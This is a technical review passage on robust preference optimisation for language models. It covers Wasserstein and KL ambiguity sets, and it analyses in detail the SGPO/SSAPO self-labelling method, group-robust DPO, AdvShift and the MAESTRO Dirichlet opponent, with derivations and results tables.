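| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

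Worst-case weights barely affected DPO but lowered LIRE's results by 8 to 13 percentage points and RRHF's by 17 points on summaries. The loss functions may explain the difference. LIRE's loss is the negative of an average reward, so a prompt whose responses are all poor has a high loss whatever the policy does. The weights also depend on the scale of the losses, so the same temperature can produce much more extreme weights for one loss function than for another.

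DoRA recovered most of the performance lost with the plain weights, but its advantage over other robust methods was small at best. With two responses per prompt, DPO with DoRA won 75.4% of comparisons using Mistral, compared with 75.2% for Dr. DPO and 77.8% for the method that assumes a flip rate. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 75.4%, 73.0% and 74.2%, respectively. The reported uncertainties are mostly between one and two points.

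The classifier also depends on having one consistent source of good responses. On UltraFeedback, whose preferred responses come from several models, adding DoRA to DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the mixed sources weakened the classifier.

### Choosing a radius

The right radius depends on users or errors that the developer hasn't seen, so no formula gives it. Xu and colleagues use temperatures from 0.005 to 5 in different KLDPO experiments and radii from 0.005 to 100 for WDPO. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the radius that scored best under the reward model was 0.008 with no flips and 0.1 with 60% flipped. A developer who doesn't know the noise level can't choose between these radii from the training data alone, and a validation set from the same source contains the same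 noise.

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which concerns decisions outside language modelling, warns that if the estimate at the centre of the ambiguity set is wrong, the method protects against shifts around the wrong point. For example, if most labellers reward fluent nonsense, a small set around their judgements contains only variations on that mistake. A set large enough to include the correct preferences would also include many implausible ones.

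*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) gives the opponent separate radii for the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels. A label radius of 0.1 lets the opponent flip up to one label in ten, so the best margin for a pair with a unanimous label is 2.2. The label radius works even with single votes, where DPO-PRO has no effect. For log-linear policies, the parameter error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is now the size of the smallest group. With separate radii, training doesn't have to prepare for every kind of shift at once, but developers have more settings to tune. The responses also stay fixed, so the set does not include the new responses the policy produces as it changes.

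### Resisting noise or serving rare users

If 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 10 choose the shorter one, those 10 may have been careless, or they may belong to a group that prefers short answers. The votes are identical either way, so no method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two explanations.

If the policy can set this pair's margin freely, the optimal margin under DPO is 2.2, which matches the observed 90%. KLDPO with a temperature of 0.5 gives the minority more weight, which lowers the optimal margin to 0.73, equivalent to a 68% majority. DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 lowers it to 1.42, or 81%. Dr. DPO at its default temperature raises the margin without limit, as though the ten minority votes were errors.

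The best choice depends on which answers future users prefer. If they split evenly between the two answers, KLDPO's margin gives an average loss of 0.76, compared with 1.20 for DPO's. If they all agree with the majority, KLDPO's loss is 0.39 and DPO's is 0.11. Dr. DPO's growing margin would give an even lower loss when users all agree with the majority, but its loss would have no upper limit when they split evenly.

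A classifier like the one in DoRA adds information beyond the votes, but it learns what preferred responses usually look like, so an answer that suits a small group may look unusual and receive a low factor. Records of who gave each label are more useful, because careless errors should be scattered across labellers while a real preference should recur within a group. With these records, a developer can let the opponent choose among groups instead of individual pairs.

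## A policy against a worst-case distribution of margins

One method is meant for developers who have too few labels for records of who gave each one to be much help. The policy learns from about 2,000 labelled pairs and then labels the rest of its training data itself. An opponent lowers some of the resulting margins to guard against mistakes in those labels. Chu and colleagues first described the method in February 2025, in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, and published the final version at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

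Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO) is the game, and Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO) is the algorithm that approximates it. The theorems are mainly about SGPO, while the experiments use SSAPO.

### The game and the Wasserstein ball

SGPO uses the same margin as DPO, written $\xi$ here. A policy's margins on $N$ pairs form a distribution $\hat P_\pi$ that gives each pair a weight of $1/N$. The policy leads by fixing its margins. The opponent follows by replacing their distribution with a worse one, at most a distance $\epsilon$ away:

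$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P:\,W_1(P,\hat P_\pi)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[-\log\sigma(\xi)\big].$$

The opponent here is a distribution, whereas in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* the leader and the follower are both policies.

The distance $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

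$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\gamma}\,|\xi-\xi'|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability in $P$ to the places where $Q$ needs it. For two equally long lists of margins, one can sort both lists and average the differences. The distributions within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\hat P_\pi$ form the Wasserstein ball, and $\epsilon$ is its radius.

Suppose three pairs have margins of −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0. Lowering the first margin by 0.3 moves the distribution a distance of 0.1, and so does lowering all three by 0.1. KLDPO's opponent could make neither change, and WDPO's opponent changes a pair's inputs instead of its margin.

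The radius is in units of margin, so one can calculate how many labelling errors a ball covers. If every margin is 0.4 and one label in five is wrong, correcting those labels turns a fifth of the margins into −0.4. This moves the distribution by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is more than the largest radius Chu and colleagues tested. Their best-performing radius, 0.01, covers one wrong label in 80 at these margins.

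The ball also moves as the policy changes. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so all the labels could be reversed without changing the distribution. Even later, the distribution does not record which pair has which margin. If half the pairs have a margin of 0.4 and half have −0.4, users who disagree with every label produce the same distribution, so their distance from the labellers is zero even though they want the opposite policy. A small distance between two distributions of margins therefore means that the current policy has a similar average loss on both, but the best policies for the two may still be very different.

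### Self-labelling and the opponent's program

SSAPO begins with ordinary DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs, followed by three stages with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each stage, the current policy generates responses to the prompts and ranks them to form new preference pairs. A solver computes the opponent's worst-case distribution, and the policy trains on the weighted pairs.

For example, suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the policy has raised response A's log-probability by 3 and lowered response B's by 1. The margin is 0.4, so by the policy's own scores A has a 60% chance of being the better response. SSAPO labels A the winner, and training on that label increases the margin. The label uses no outside information, so if B was in fact better, the policy becomes more confident in a mistake, which is the risk the opponent is supposed to limit.

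Finding the opponent's distribution takes an approximation. Chu and colleagues replace the curve $-\log\sigma(\xi)$ with the highest of $K$ straight lines $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$, each tangent to the curve from below. A result by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then turns the search over distributions into a finite problem:

$$\max_{s,\,q}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{ik}\,\ell_k\!\left(\hat\xi_i-\frac{q_{ik}}{s_{ik}}\right)$$

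$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i,k}|q_{ik}|\le\epsilon,\qquad \sum_{k}s_{ik}=1,\qquad s_{ik}\ge 0.$$

The opponent splits pair $i$ into $K$ parts. Part $k$ has a share $s_{ik}$ of the pair's weight and moves down by $q_{ik}/s_{ik}$. The first constraint limits the average movement to the radius.

The February version calls the approximate loss concave, but it is convex because it is the maximum of several straight lines. This error does not affect the result, which requires only that each line be concave, as all straight lines are.

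The placement of the tangents matters more. Each tangent touches the loss at a chosen margin, which can be any number, but the February version suggests spacing these points evenly between 0 and 1 because the sigmoid's outputs lie in that range. With this spacing, the steepest tangent has a slope of −1/2. At a margin of −3, the approximate loss is 2.19, while the true loss is 3.05. The approximation therefore understates how much damage the opponent can do by making margins negative.

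The solver is also slow. SSAPO splits the pairs at random into groups of 100, solves the problem separately for each group and averages the results. In a test, the running time rose from 45 minutes with groups of 100 to 206 minutes with groups of 200 and 630 minutes with groups of 300. If the running time kept growing at that rate, groups of 3,000 would take more than 100 days.

The step that passes the opponent's choice to the policy has a more basic problem. In the final version's algorithm, the weight of pair $i$ is the sum of its shares $s_{ik}$. The program requires that sum to be 1, so every pair gets the same weight whatever the radius, and the printed update is ordinary DPO on self-labelled pairs. Reweighting is the wrong way to express this opponent's choice, because a Wasserstein opponent moves the pairs without changing each one's total weight.

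The published results do vary with the radius. Either the code computes the weights in a way the printed algorithm does not describe, or the variation has another cause, such as chance.

### What changed between the two versions

According to the February version, the procedure converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate from any starting point, meaning that each step shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed proportion. If each step removes 10% of the error, the error falls a hundredfold in 44 steps. The claim mattered because the same version criticised earlier adversarial methods for lacking equilibrium guarantees.

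The final version proves this only for starting points near the equilibrium, and only if the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. The function $\log\sigma(\xi)$ has a curvature of 0.25 at a margin of 0, but only 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The curvature approaches zero as the margin grows, so the condition fails unless the margins are bounded. Even then, an objective that is strongly concave in the margins need not be concave in a network's weights.

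The other change is to a lower bound on DPO's regret, which Chu and colleagues use to argue that DPO is less robust than SGPO. The final version adds a stability assumption to the proof. Some such assumption is necessary, because a large shift need not harm DPO at all. Suppose future users ask different questions from the labellers but agree with them about every answer. If DPO's policy already does as well as possible on the users' questions, its regret is zero, however much the mix of questions has changed.

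The final version keeps the main result, an upper bound proportional to $\epsilon$ on SGPO's regret for any distribution inside the ball. Its abstract describes this as formal robustness to annotation noise, including noise in the policy's own labels.

### With unrestricted margins, the opponent adds a constant

The checks that follow are not from Chu and colleagues, although the first starts from a lemma in their final version. By that lemma, if margins can be any real numbers, the worst case has a simple form:

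$$\sup_{P:\,W_1(P,\hat P_\pi)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log\sigma(\xi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_\pi}\big[-\log\sigma(\xi)\big]+\epsilon.$$

The first term on the right is the DPO loss, and the second does not depend on the policy. In the paper's notation, where the policy maximises its objective, the second term is subtracted. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss therefore also minimises the robust loss. The two losses have the same gradient, so training on either from the same starting point gives the same policy at every step.

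The constant is $\epsilon$ because the loss never rises by more than the margin falls, which limits the increase to $\epsilon$, and the opponent can get arbitrarily close to that limit. It does this by moving a tiny share of the weight to a very negative margin, where the slope of the loss is close to 1.

The table shows this for the three margins of −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, whose average loss is 0.638. Each choice uses the full radius of 0.1.

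| The opponent's choice | Rise in the average loss |
|---|---|
| Lower all three margins by 0.1 | 0.042 |
| Lower the smallest margin by 0.3 | 0.076 |
| Lower 1% of the smallest pair's weight by 30 | 0.0990 |
| Lower 0.1% of the smallest pair's weight by 300 | 0.0999 |

The slope is below 1 everywhere, so the opponent never reaches a rise of exactly 0.1 and can always improve on its last choice. As the follower, it therefore has no best reply, which a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. So the equilibrium Chu and colleagues define does not exist when margins are unrestricted and the radius is positive.

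This does not conflict with the existence result of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, which assumes that both players choose from closed, bounded sets. The Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves on average, but not how far any one piece of it can move.

The policy may have no best choice either. If each pair has a single label and the policy can set the margins freely, increasing them always lowers the DPO loss, which approaches zero without reaching it.

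The lemma also undermines the comparison with DPO. If the two methods share a best policy, its regret is the same whichever method finds it, so any lower bound on DPO's regret also applies to SGPO. However, nothing in this version of the game should cause cycling, because the opponent's contribution is the same for every policy and the policy never has to undo an earlier step in response to it.

### The regret bound also holds for DPO

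As printed in the final version, performance is the average of $\log\sigma(\xi)$ over a given distribution of margins. Each margin already includes the policy's scores, so once that distribution is fixed, the policy no longer appears in the formula. Read literally, the formula gives every policy, even an untrained one, the same performance and zero regret. The upper bound on SGPO's regret then holds trivially, and a positive lower bound on DPO's regret would be false.

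The February version's definitions avoid this, because performance depends on both the policy and the distribution. Let $J(\pi,P)$ be the average of $\log\sigma$ over policy $\pi$'s margins when the pairs come from $P$. Suppose, as the regret bound requires, that moving from the training distribution $\hat P$ to any $P$ in the ball changes no policy's performance by more than $\epsilon$. If $\pi_P$ is the best policy for $P$, then

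$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi_P,P)&\le J(\pi_P,\hat P)+\epsilon\le J(\pi_{\text{DPO}},\hat P)+\epsilon\\&\le J(\pi_{\text{DPO}},P)+2\epsilon.\end{aligned}$$

The middle inequality holds because DPO's policy is by definition the best on the training data. The other two follow from the limit on how much performance can change. DPO's regret inside the ball is therefore at most $2\epsilon$, the same bound that Chu and colleagues state for SGPO.

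The corresponding argument for a robust policy $\pi_{\text{rob}}$ compares worst cases:

$$J(\pi_{\text{rob}},P)\ \ge\ \min_{Q}J(\pi_{\text{rob}},Q)\ \ge\ \min_{Q}J(\pi_P,Q)\ \ge\ J(\pi_P,P)-2\epsilon.$$

Here $Q$ ranges over the ball, and the last step holds because a policy's performance differs by at most $2\epsilon$ between any two distributions in the ball. Neither argument gives a reason to favour one policy over the other. A robust policy has a better worst case by construction, which could be an advantage, but the regret bound does not measure it.

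Both bounds require the shift to be small for every policy, including the unknown $\pi_P$. A developer can compare the trained policy's margins on new and old data, but this does not check the condition, as the example of users with reversed preferences shows.

### What clipping the margins changes

If the margins cannot fall below some limit, such as −3, the opponent has a best reply, and that reply no longer adds the same amount for every policy.

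The loss gets steeper as margins fall, so it never pays the opponent to move a piece of weight only part of the way. The best destination is always the limit itself. The return on moving a pair there is the rise in loss divided by the distance. For the three example pairs, it is:

| Margin | Loss | Distance to −3 | Rise in loss per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.313 | 2.0 | 0.868 |
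| 0.5 | 0.474 | 3.5 | 0.736 |
| 2.0 | 0.127 | 5.0 | 0.584 |

The opponent moves pairs in order of margin, starting with the smallest, until it has used up the radius, because moving the smallest margin raises the loss most per unit of radius. With a radius of 0.1, it can move 15% of the first pair's weight to −3, which raises the average loss by 0.087. With a radius of 1, it can move all of that pair's weight and 29% of the next pair's.

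This procedure gives the exact worst case for any number of pairs and requires little more than sorting the margins. A computer can sort 58,000 of them in a fraction of a second. SSAPO's tangents, solver and random groups are therefore unnecessary for this problem.

With clipping, the policy's gradient also differs from DPO's, because raising the smallest margins now reduces the opponent's return. The difference is small. In the example, the loss gradient on the smallest margin grows by 2.8% with a radius of 0.1 and by 0.28% with a radius of 0.01. The slope of $-\log\sigma$ changes by at most 1/4 per unit of margin, so the opponent adds at most $\epsilon/8$ to the gradient, summed over all pairs. At a radius of 0.01, this bound is 0.00125, compared with 0.5 for DPO's gradient, summed in the same way, when the margins are zero.

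The extra gradient also does little to protect against wrong labels. It strengthens the policy's preference for the existing label on the pairs where the policy is least confident. If the policy ranks responses by the same scores that define the margin, its new labels all start with margins of zero or more, and those near zero are close to guesses. At a small radius, the opponent slightly strengthens the policy's preference for these near-guesses. KLDPO has the same tendency, and Dr. DPO has the opposite.

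Clipping is more useful for the theory. If the policy's set of choices is also closed and bounded, the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium by the existence result of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan. Bounded margins also keep the curvature of $\log\sigma$ above a fixed level, which removes one obstacle to the convergence theorem, but the obstacle from the network's weights remains.

### Results with 2,000 labelled pairs

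Chu and colleagues kept the original labels for 2,000 of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 samples (3.3%). They describe these labels as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. The policies were Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on example conversations, and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Meta had already trained the Llama model on a large amount of preference data, so its results are weaker evidence about learning from few labels.

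They evaluated the policies on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10 on tasks such as mathematics, coding and writing. SPA, the closest baseline, is a self-labelling method without an opponent.

| Policy and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
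|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Mistral, iterated DPO with a reward model | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
| Mistral, iterated DPO with a language model as judge | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |
| Mistral, SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Mistral, SSAPO | 24.44% | 35.82% | 6.68 |
| Llama, DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 20.61% | 18.04% | not reported |
| Llama, SPA | 21.85% | 24.95% | 7.86 |
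| Llama, SSAPO | 33.33% | 40.12% | 8.03 |

SSAPO was far ahead on AlpacaEval with both models. With Mistral, it also beat the 11.75% length-controlled win rate of Zephyr, a policy based on the same model and trained on all the labels.

The MT-Bench results are less favourable. Chu and colleagues write that they corroborate the improvement, but only Llama improved. Mistral scored slightly lower with SSAPO than with DPO on the 2,000 pairs, and lower than with SPA. On AlpacaEval, the Mistral policy beat Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, by 24.44% to 21.4%. Labelling its own answers probably taught the seven-billion-parameter model a style that the judge prefers, rather than making it more capable than a model seventeen times its size.

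### How much the opponent contributed

SSAPO also trains on tens of thousands of extra pairs, so comparing it with DPO on the 2,000 pairs cannot isolate the effect of the opponent. A better comparison is with SSAPO at a radius of zero, which labels its own data in the same way but has no opponent. Chu and colleagues ran this version with Mistral.

| Radius | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
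|---|---|---|
| 0 (no opponent) | 19.76% | 26.58% |
| 0.01 | 24.44% | 35.82% |
| 0.03 | 22.42% | 32.30% |
| 0.05 | 23.20% | 32.92% |
| 0.1 | 19.78% | 25.84% |

Self-labelling alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.03% to 19.76%, a gain of 10.7 percentage points. Adding the opponent at a radius of 0.01 raised it by another 4.7 points, so the opponent accounts for at most about 30% of the total improvement. That estimate is probably too high, because 0.01 was the best of four positive radii on the same benchmark used for the headline result. At a radius of 0.1, the opponent's contribution disappeared.

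Even without the opponent, SSAPO was 4.4 points ahead of SPA, a gap nearly as large as the gain attributed to the opponent. Differences in implementation may explain this gap, because Chu and colleagues took most of the baseline figures from the SPA paper.

Other tests indicate how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the opponent. Increasing the number of tangents from six to seven lowered the length-controlled win rate from 23.20% to 19.05%. Chu and colleagues suggest that more tangents may complicate the optimisation or amplify small errors. But if the tangents are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with one at each end, the approximate losses with six and seven tangents never differ by more than about 0.001. A change that small should have almost no effect on what the policy learns, so the 4.15-point drop seems to come from variation between runs or a solver that failed to find the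 optimum.

Chu and colleagues also repeated the training with three different sets of 2,000 labelled pairs. One of these runs has the same figures as the run with a radius of 0.05.

| Set of labelled pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.43% | 29.10% | 2,648 |
| Second | 23.20% | 32.92% | 3,416 |
| Third | 23.75% | 24.47% | 2,121 |

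The length-controlled win rates are close together, which is some evidence that the gain over a radius of zero is real. The raw win rates differ by 8.5 points, almost as much as the 9.2 points gained from the best radius. They also rise with answer length, so at least part of a higher raw win rate may come from longer responses. Chu and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to using one radius for all three sets, and propose an adaptive radius as future work. Training with and without the opponent on each set would be a stronger test, since the radius-zero result comes from a single run.

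The test of group size is harder to interpret. With groups of 100, 200 and 300, the length-controlled win rates were 13.70%, 14.81% and 16.95%. Chu and colleagues conclude that larger groups allow finer reweighting. But 100 is also the default in the main experiments, where the win rate was 24.44%, so some other setting must have differed. All three results are also below the 19.76% that SSAPO achieved with no opponent. In the exact game with unrestricted margins, there is no reason for group size to matter, because the opponent raises each group's average loss by $\epsilon$, which raises the average over all the pairs by $\epsilon$.

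Mistral's performance rose steadily over the first two rounds of self-labelling. Chu and colleagues do not claim the same for the third round, which used the most prompts. Three rounds are too few to show whether performance eventually levels off or self-labelling starts to reinforce its own errors. None of the theorems covers this loop, because they take the labelled pairs as given, while in SSAPO the policy determines the next pairs and labels.

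The final version adds a direct test of label noise by flipping 25% of the labels, which made Mistral's results worse and Llama's better. Random errors contain no information about what users want, so Llama's improvement is more likely due to chance or a side effect, such as a change in style, than to robustness. The regret bound does not show whether robustness helped either, because if the margins are 0.4, flipping a quarter of the labels moves the distribution by 0.2, which is twenty times the best-performing radius.

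Chu and colleagues ran the radius tests only on Mistral, to save compute, so it is unknown how much of Llama's gain comes from the opponent. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 11.5 points higher with SSAPO than with SPA, the largest gap between SSAPO and another self-labelling method in their results. Training Llama with a radius of zero would show how much of that gap remains without an opponent.

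## Opponents that choose among groups or objectives

When developers know which group of users each preference pair came from, the opponent can shift weight between groups instead of between individual pairs. With $K$ groups, the policy minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\alpha_g=1,$$

where $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s pairs. The opponent does best by putting all its weight on the group with the highest loss. If it did so at every step, it would switch abruptly whenever another group became the worst, so most methods change the weights gradually. They multiply each weight by an exponential of the group's loss and rescale the results to sum to 1:

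$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h\alpha_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 0.9. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the weights are multiplied by 1.65 and 2.46, then normalised to 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stay the same, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69 after the second step and 0.02 and 0.98 after the tenth. The weights therefore depend on all past losses, while KLDPO's weights for single pairs depend only on current losses.

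### Group robust preference optimisation

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this opponent for DPO. Its method, GRPO, is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same abbreviation. The method also adds the group's name or description to each prompt, so the policy can learn different answers for different groups. The developer then has to know each user's group after release.

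Each training step draws one pair at random from the whole dataset. The algorithm raises the weight of that pair's group, then takes a gradient step on the policy, scaled by the new weight. Small groups come up rarely, so the algorithm divides both updates by the group's share of the data. With a step size of 0.1 and a loss of 0.7, one pair multiplies its group's weight by 4.1 if the group has 5% of the data, but by only 1.08 if it has 95%. The correction is right on average, but it makes a small group's weight move in rare, large jumps.

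For log-linear policies, the objective is convex in the policy's parameters and linear in the group weights, so a minimax theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium if the parameters are bounded. Ramesh and colleagues also prove that the gap between the average iterate's worst-group loss and the minimum shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The proof requires a convex, bounded loss that changes at a limited rate. Training only a language model's last layer meets these conditions, but training the whole network does not. The printed algorithm returns the last iterate rather than the average that the theorem covers.

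In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, the method had a lower worst-group loss than DPO. It also beat a simpler method that gives each group the same total weight, but by a smaller margin when the groups differed only in size. Developers whose only problem is a small group can therefore get much of the benefit from equal weighting, without an opponent.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was a country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. They replaced DPO's loss with the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss, which pulls the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target. Over five runs, the opponent lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy. It put more weight on the second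 and fifth groups, where the model was weakest before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Both had more data than India or China, so a shortage of data would not explain the weakness.

### When the opponent learns too slowly or too fast

Earlier experiments on images show how much the opponent's learning rate can matter. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers used on a different mix of classes from the one they were trained on. Its network had an average error of about 24% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but up to about 80% on some classes. One baseline, by Mohri and colleagues, trained against the worst class with no limit on the class weights. The opponent's learning rate was either so small that the result resembled ordinary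 training or so large that training failed.

Sampling noise helps explain why no setting worked. Suppose only one image in a batch of 250 belongs to a given class, and its loss is 2. Correcting for the class's 0.1% share of the data gives an estimated class loss of 8, while every class missing from the batch gets an estimate of 0. With a step size of 1, that image multiplies the class's weight by about 3,000. A step size of 0.001 reduces the change to 0.8%, but at that step size a class whose true loss is 0.4 higher than another's needs about 1,700 steps to double its relative weight.

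Zhang and colleagues' AdvShift pulls the class weights back towards the training proportions when their KL divergence exceeds a radius. It also caps the class losses at 2 when updating the weights, and adds a small constant to keep every weight above zero. Under the worst mix of classes, it reduced the error by about 8 percentage points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on new ones. The best radius was 0.1, and training became increasingly unstable at larger ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the unrestricted baseline did better and eventually matched AdvShift. Preference datasets usually have far fewer groups, so the problem is probably milder there, except when a group is very small.

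Zhang and colleagues also tried fixing the class weights from the start at the mix that was worst for an ordinary classifier. This did not reduce the error on hard classes as AdvShift did, and it made performance on easy classes much worse. They suggest that the network struggled because it had to fit difficult patterns too early. An opponent that starts with equal weights and then adapts them avoids this problem.

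Their convergence theorem does not require a convex loss for the network, but it guarantees only an approximate stationary point of the worst-case loss. The bound on the number of steps grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. The proof also updates the opponent faster than the network, with a step size 100 times as large over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan's results on local minimax points also support using a fast opponent, but the ImageNet experiments show that noise limits how fast it can be.

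### Group, prompt and preference shifts in one ambiguity set

Because Jian and Yang give TPO's opponent separate radii for groups, prompts and labels, the worst case splits into nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g\omega_g\ \max_{Q_g}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[-\log\sigma(\xi)+\rho_S\max(0,\xi)\big].$$

Here $\omega$ is the vector of group weights, $Q_g$ is a shifted distribution of group $g$'s prompts, and $\xi$ is the margin. The last term accounts for letting the opponent flip a share $\rho_S$ of the labels.

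For example, suppose a majority group supplies 80% of the pairs, each with a margin of 1.0 and a loss of 0.31. A label radius of 0.1 raises that loss to 0.41, and small prompt changes that lower the margins to 0.8 raise it further to 0.45. If the minority group's loss is 0.9 after the same two changes, the average loss over all pairs is 0.54. A group radius of 0.1 then lets the opponent move ten percentage points of weight to the minority, which raises the average to 0.59.

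At each training step, the opponent first moves the prompts' embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. It then applies an exponential update to the group weights and projects them back to within the radius of the training proportions. Finally, the policy takes a gradient step with the opponent's choices held fixed. The group weights are updated gradually to smooth out the noise in single-batch estimates, although the exact worst weights would be easy to compute by moving weight from the groups with the lowest losses to the one with the highest.

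The theorem compares the best policy for the sampled data with the best one for the whole population, and its rate depends on the size of the smallest group. It does not show that the three alternating updates reach either policy. The constants are also large. The bound is informative at 95% confidence only if the smallest group has more than 40 million pairs, given six groups, $\beta=0.1$, parameters and features of length at most 1, a coverage constant of 0.1 and a label radius of 0.1.

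Jian and Yang tested TPO on short social-media texts that express emotions. Small language models continued each text from its first four tokens, and the best and worst of eight completions were chosen using a reward weighted 80% towards fear and 20% towards anger. A clustering algorithm divided the data into six groups, each making up between 3% and 40% of the training data. The policy was then tested with groups of equal size, with synonyms replacing words in the prompts, with the weights on fear and anger reversed, or with all three changes. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the policy ranked correctly, averaged over three runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

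| Training | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | Group shift, average | Group shift, worst group | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 76.15 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 76.76 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 82.84 | 80.43 | 84.37 | 79.65 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 82.77 | 77.98 | 83.24 | 76.11 |
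| TPO, all three | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 81.65 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

Group weights alone barely changed worst-group accuracy, even under the group shift they are meant for. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 83.39%, against 83.44% for DPO. The prompt changes account for most of the improvement in the table. Averaged over the four shifts, the full method's gain in worst-group accuracy over DPO ranged from 0.45 points with that Llama model to 4.72 points with a three-billion-parameter one.

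But the experiment was a poor test of group weights. The test distribution lay outside the ambiguity set, because making the groups equal in size moves 32% of the weight and the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. They also chose the settings by average accuracy on validation data with the training proportions, which does not favour settings that protect against a group shift. They used the same reward to label every group, so the groups differed in their texts but not in their preferences. A test with users who disagree with one another would be more relevant.

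### A Dirichlet opponent for conflicting objectives

The opponent can also choose among objectives. Users may differ in whether they want a chatbot to prioritise harmlessness or helpfulness. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single policy for both preferences, with the desired trade-off written into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A reward model scores each objective, and the policy's return at a trade-off $w$ is the average of these scores, weighted by $w$. The opponent chooses which trade-offs the policy is trained on.

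If the opponent chose only the worst trade-off, the training target could change abruptly. Suppose the policy's return is 0.50 with 30% of the weight on harmlessness and 0.51 with 70%. The opponent would pick the 30% weighting until its return rose above 0.51, then switch to the 70% weighting. The policy could then lose some of the progress it had made on the first weighting.

In their method, MAESTRO, the opponent therefore chooses a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over many trade-offs. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters. The values (1, 1) make all trade-offs equally likely, (5, 5) favours even ones, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. Writing $a$ for the parameters, $J_m$ for the expected score on objective $m$ and $\pi_w$ for the policy's behaviour at trade-off $w$, the objective is

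$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(a)}\Big[\sum_m w_m\,J_m(\pi_w)\Big].$$

At each step, the opponent samples eight trade-offs $w_j$ and scores the policy's responses, giving payoffs $R_j$ with mean $\bar R$. It then updates each parameter by

$$a_i\leftarrow a_i\,e^{-\eta\hat g_i},\qquad \hat g_i=\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\Big(\log w_{j,i}-\psi(a_i)+\psi\big(\textstyle\sum_m a_m\big)\Big),$$

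where $\psi$ is the digamma function. The last factor measures how much a higher $a_i$ would raise the probability of drawing $w_j$, so the update makes trade-offs with low payoffs more likely. The policy then trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 64 prompts with trade-offs drawn from the new distribution.

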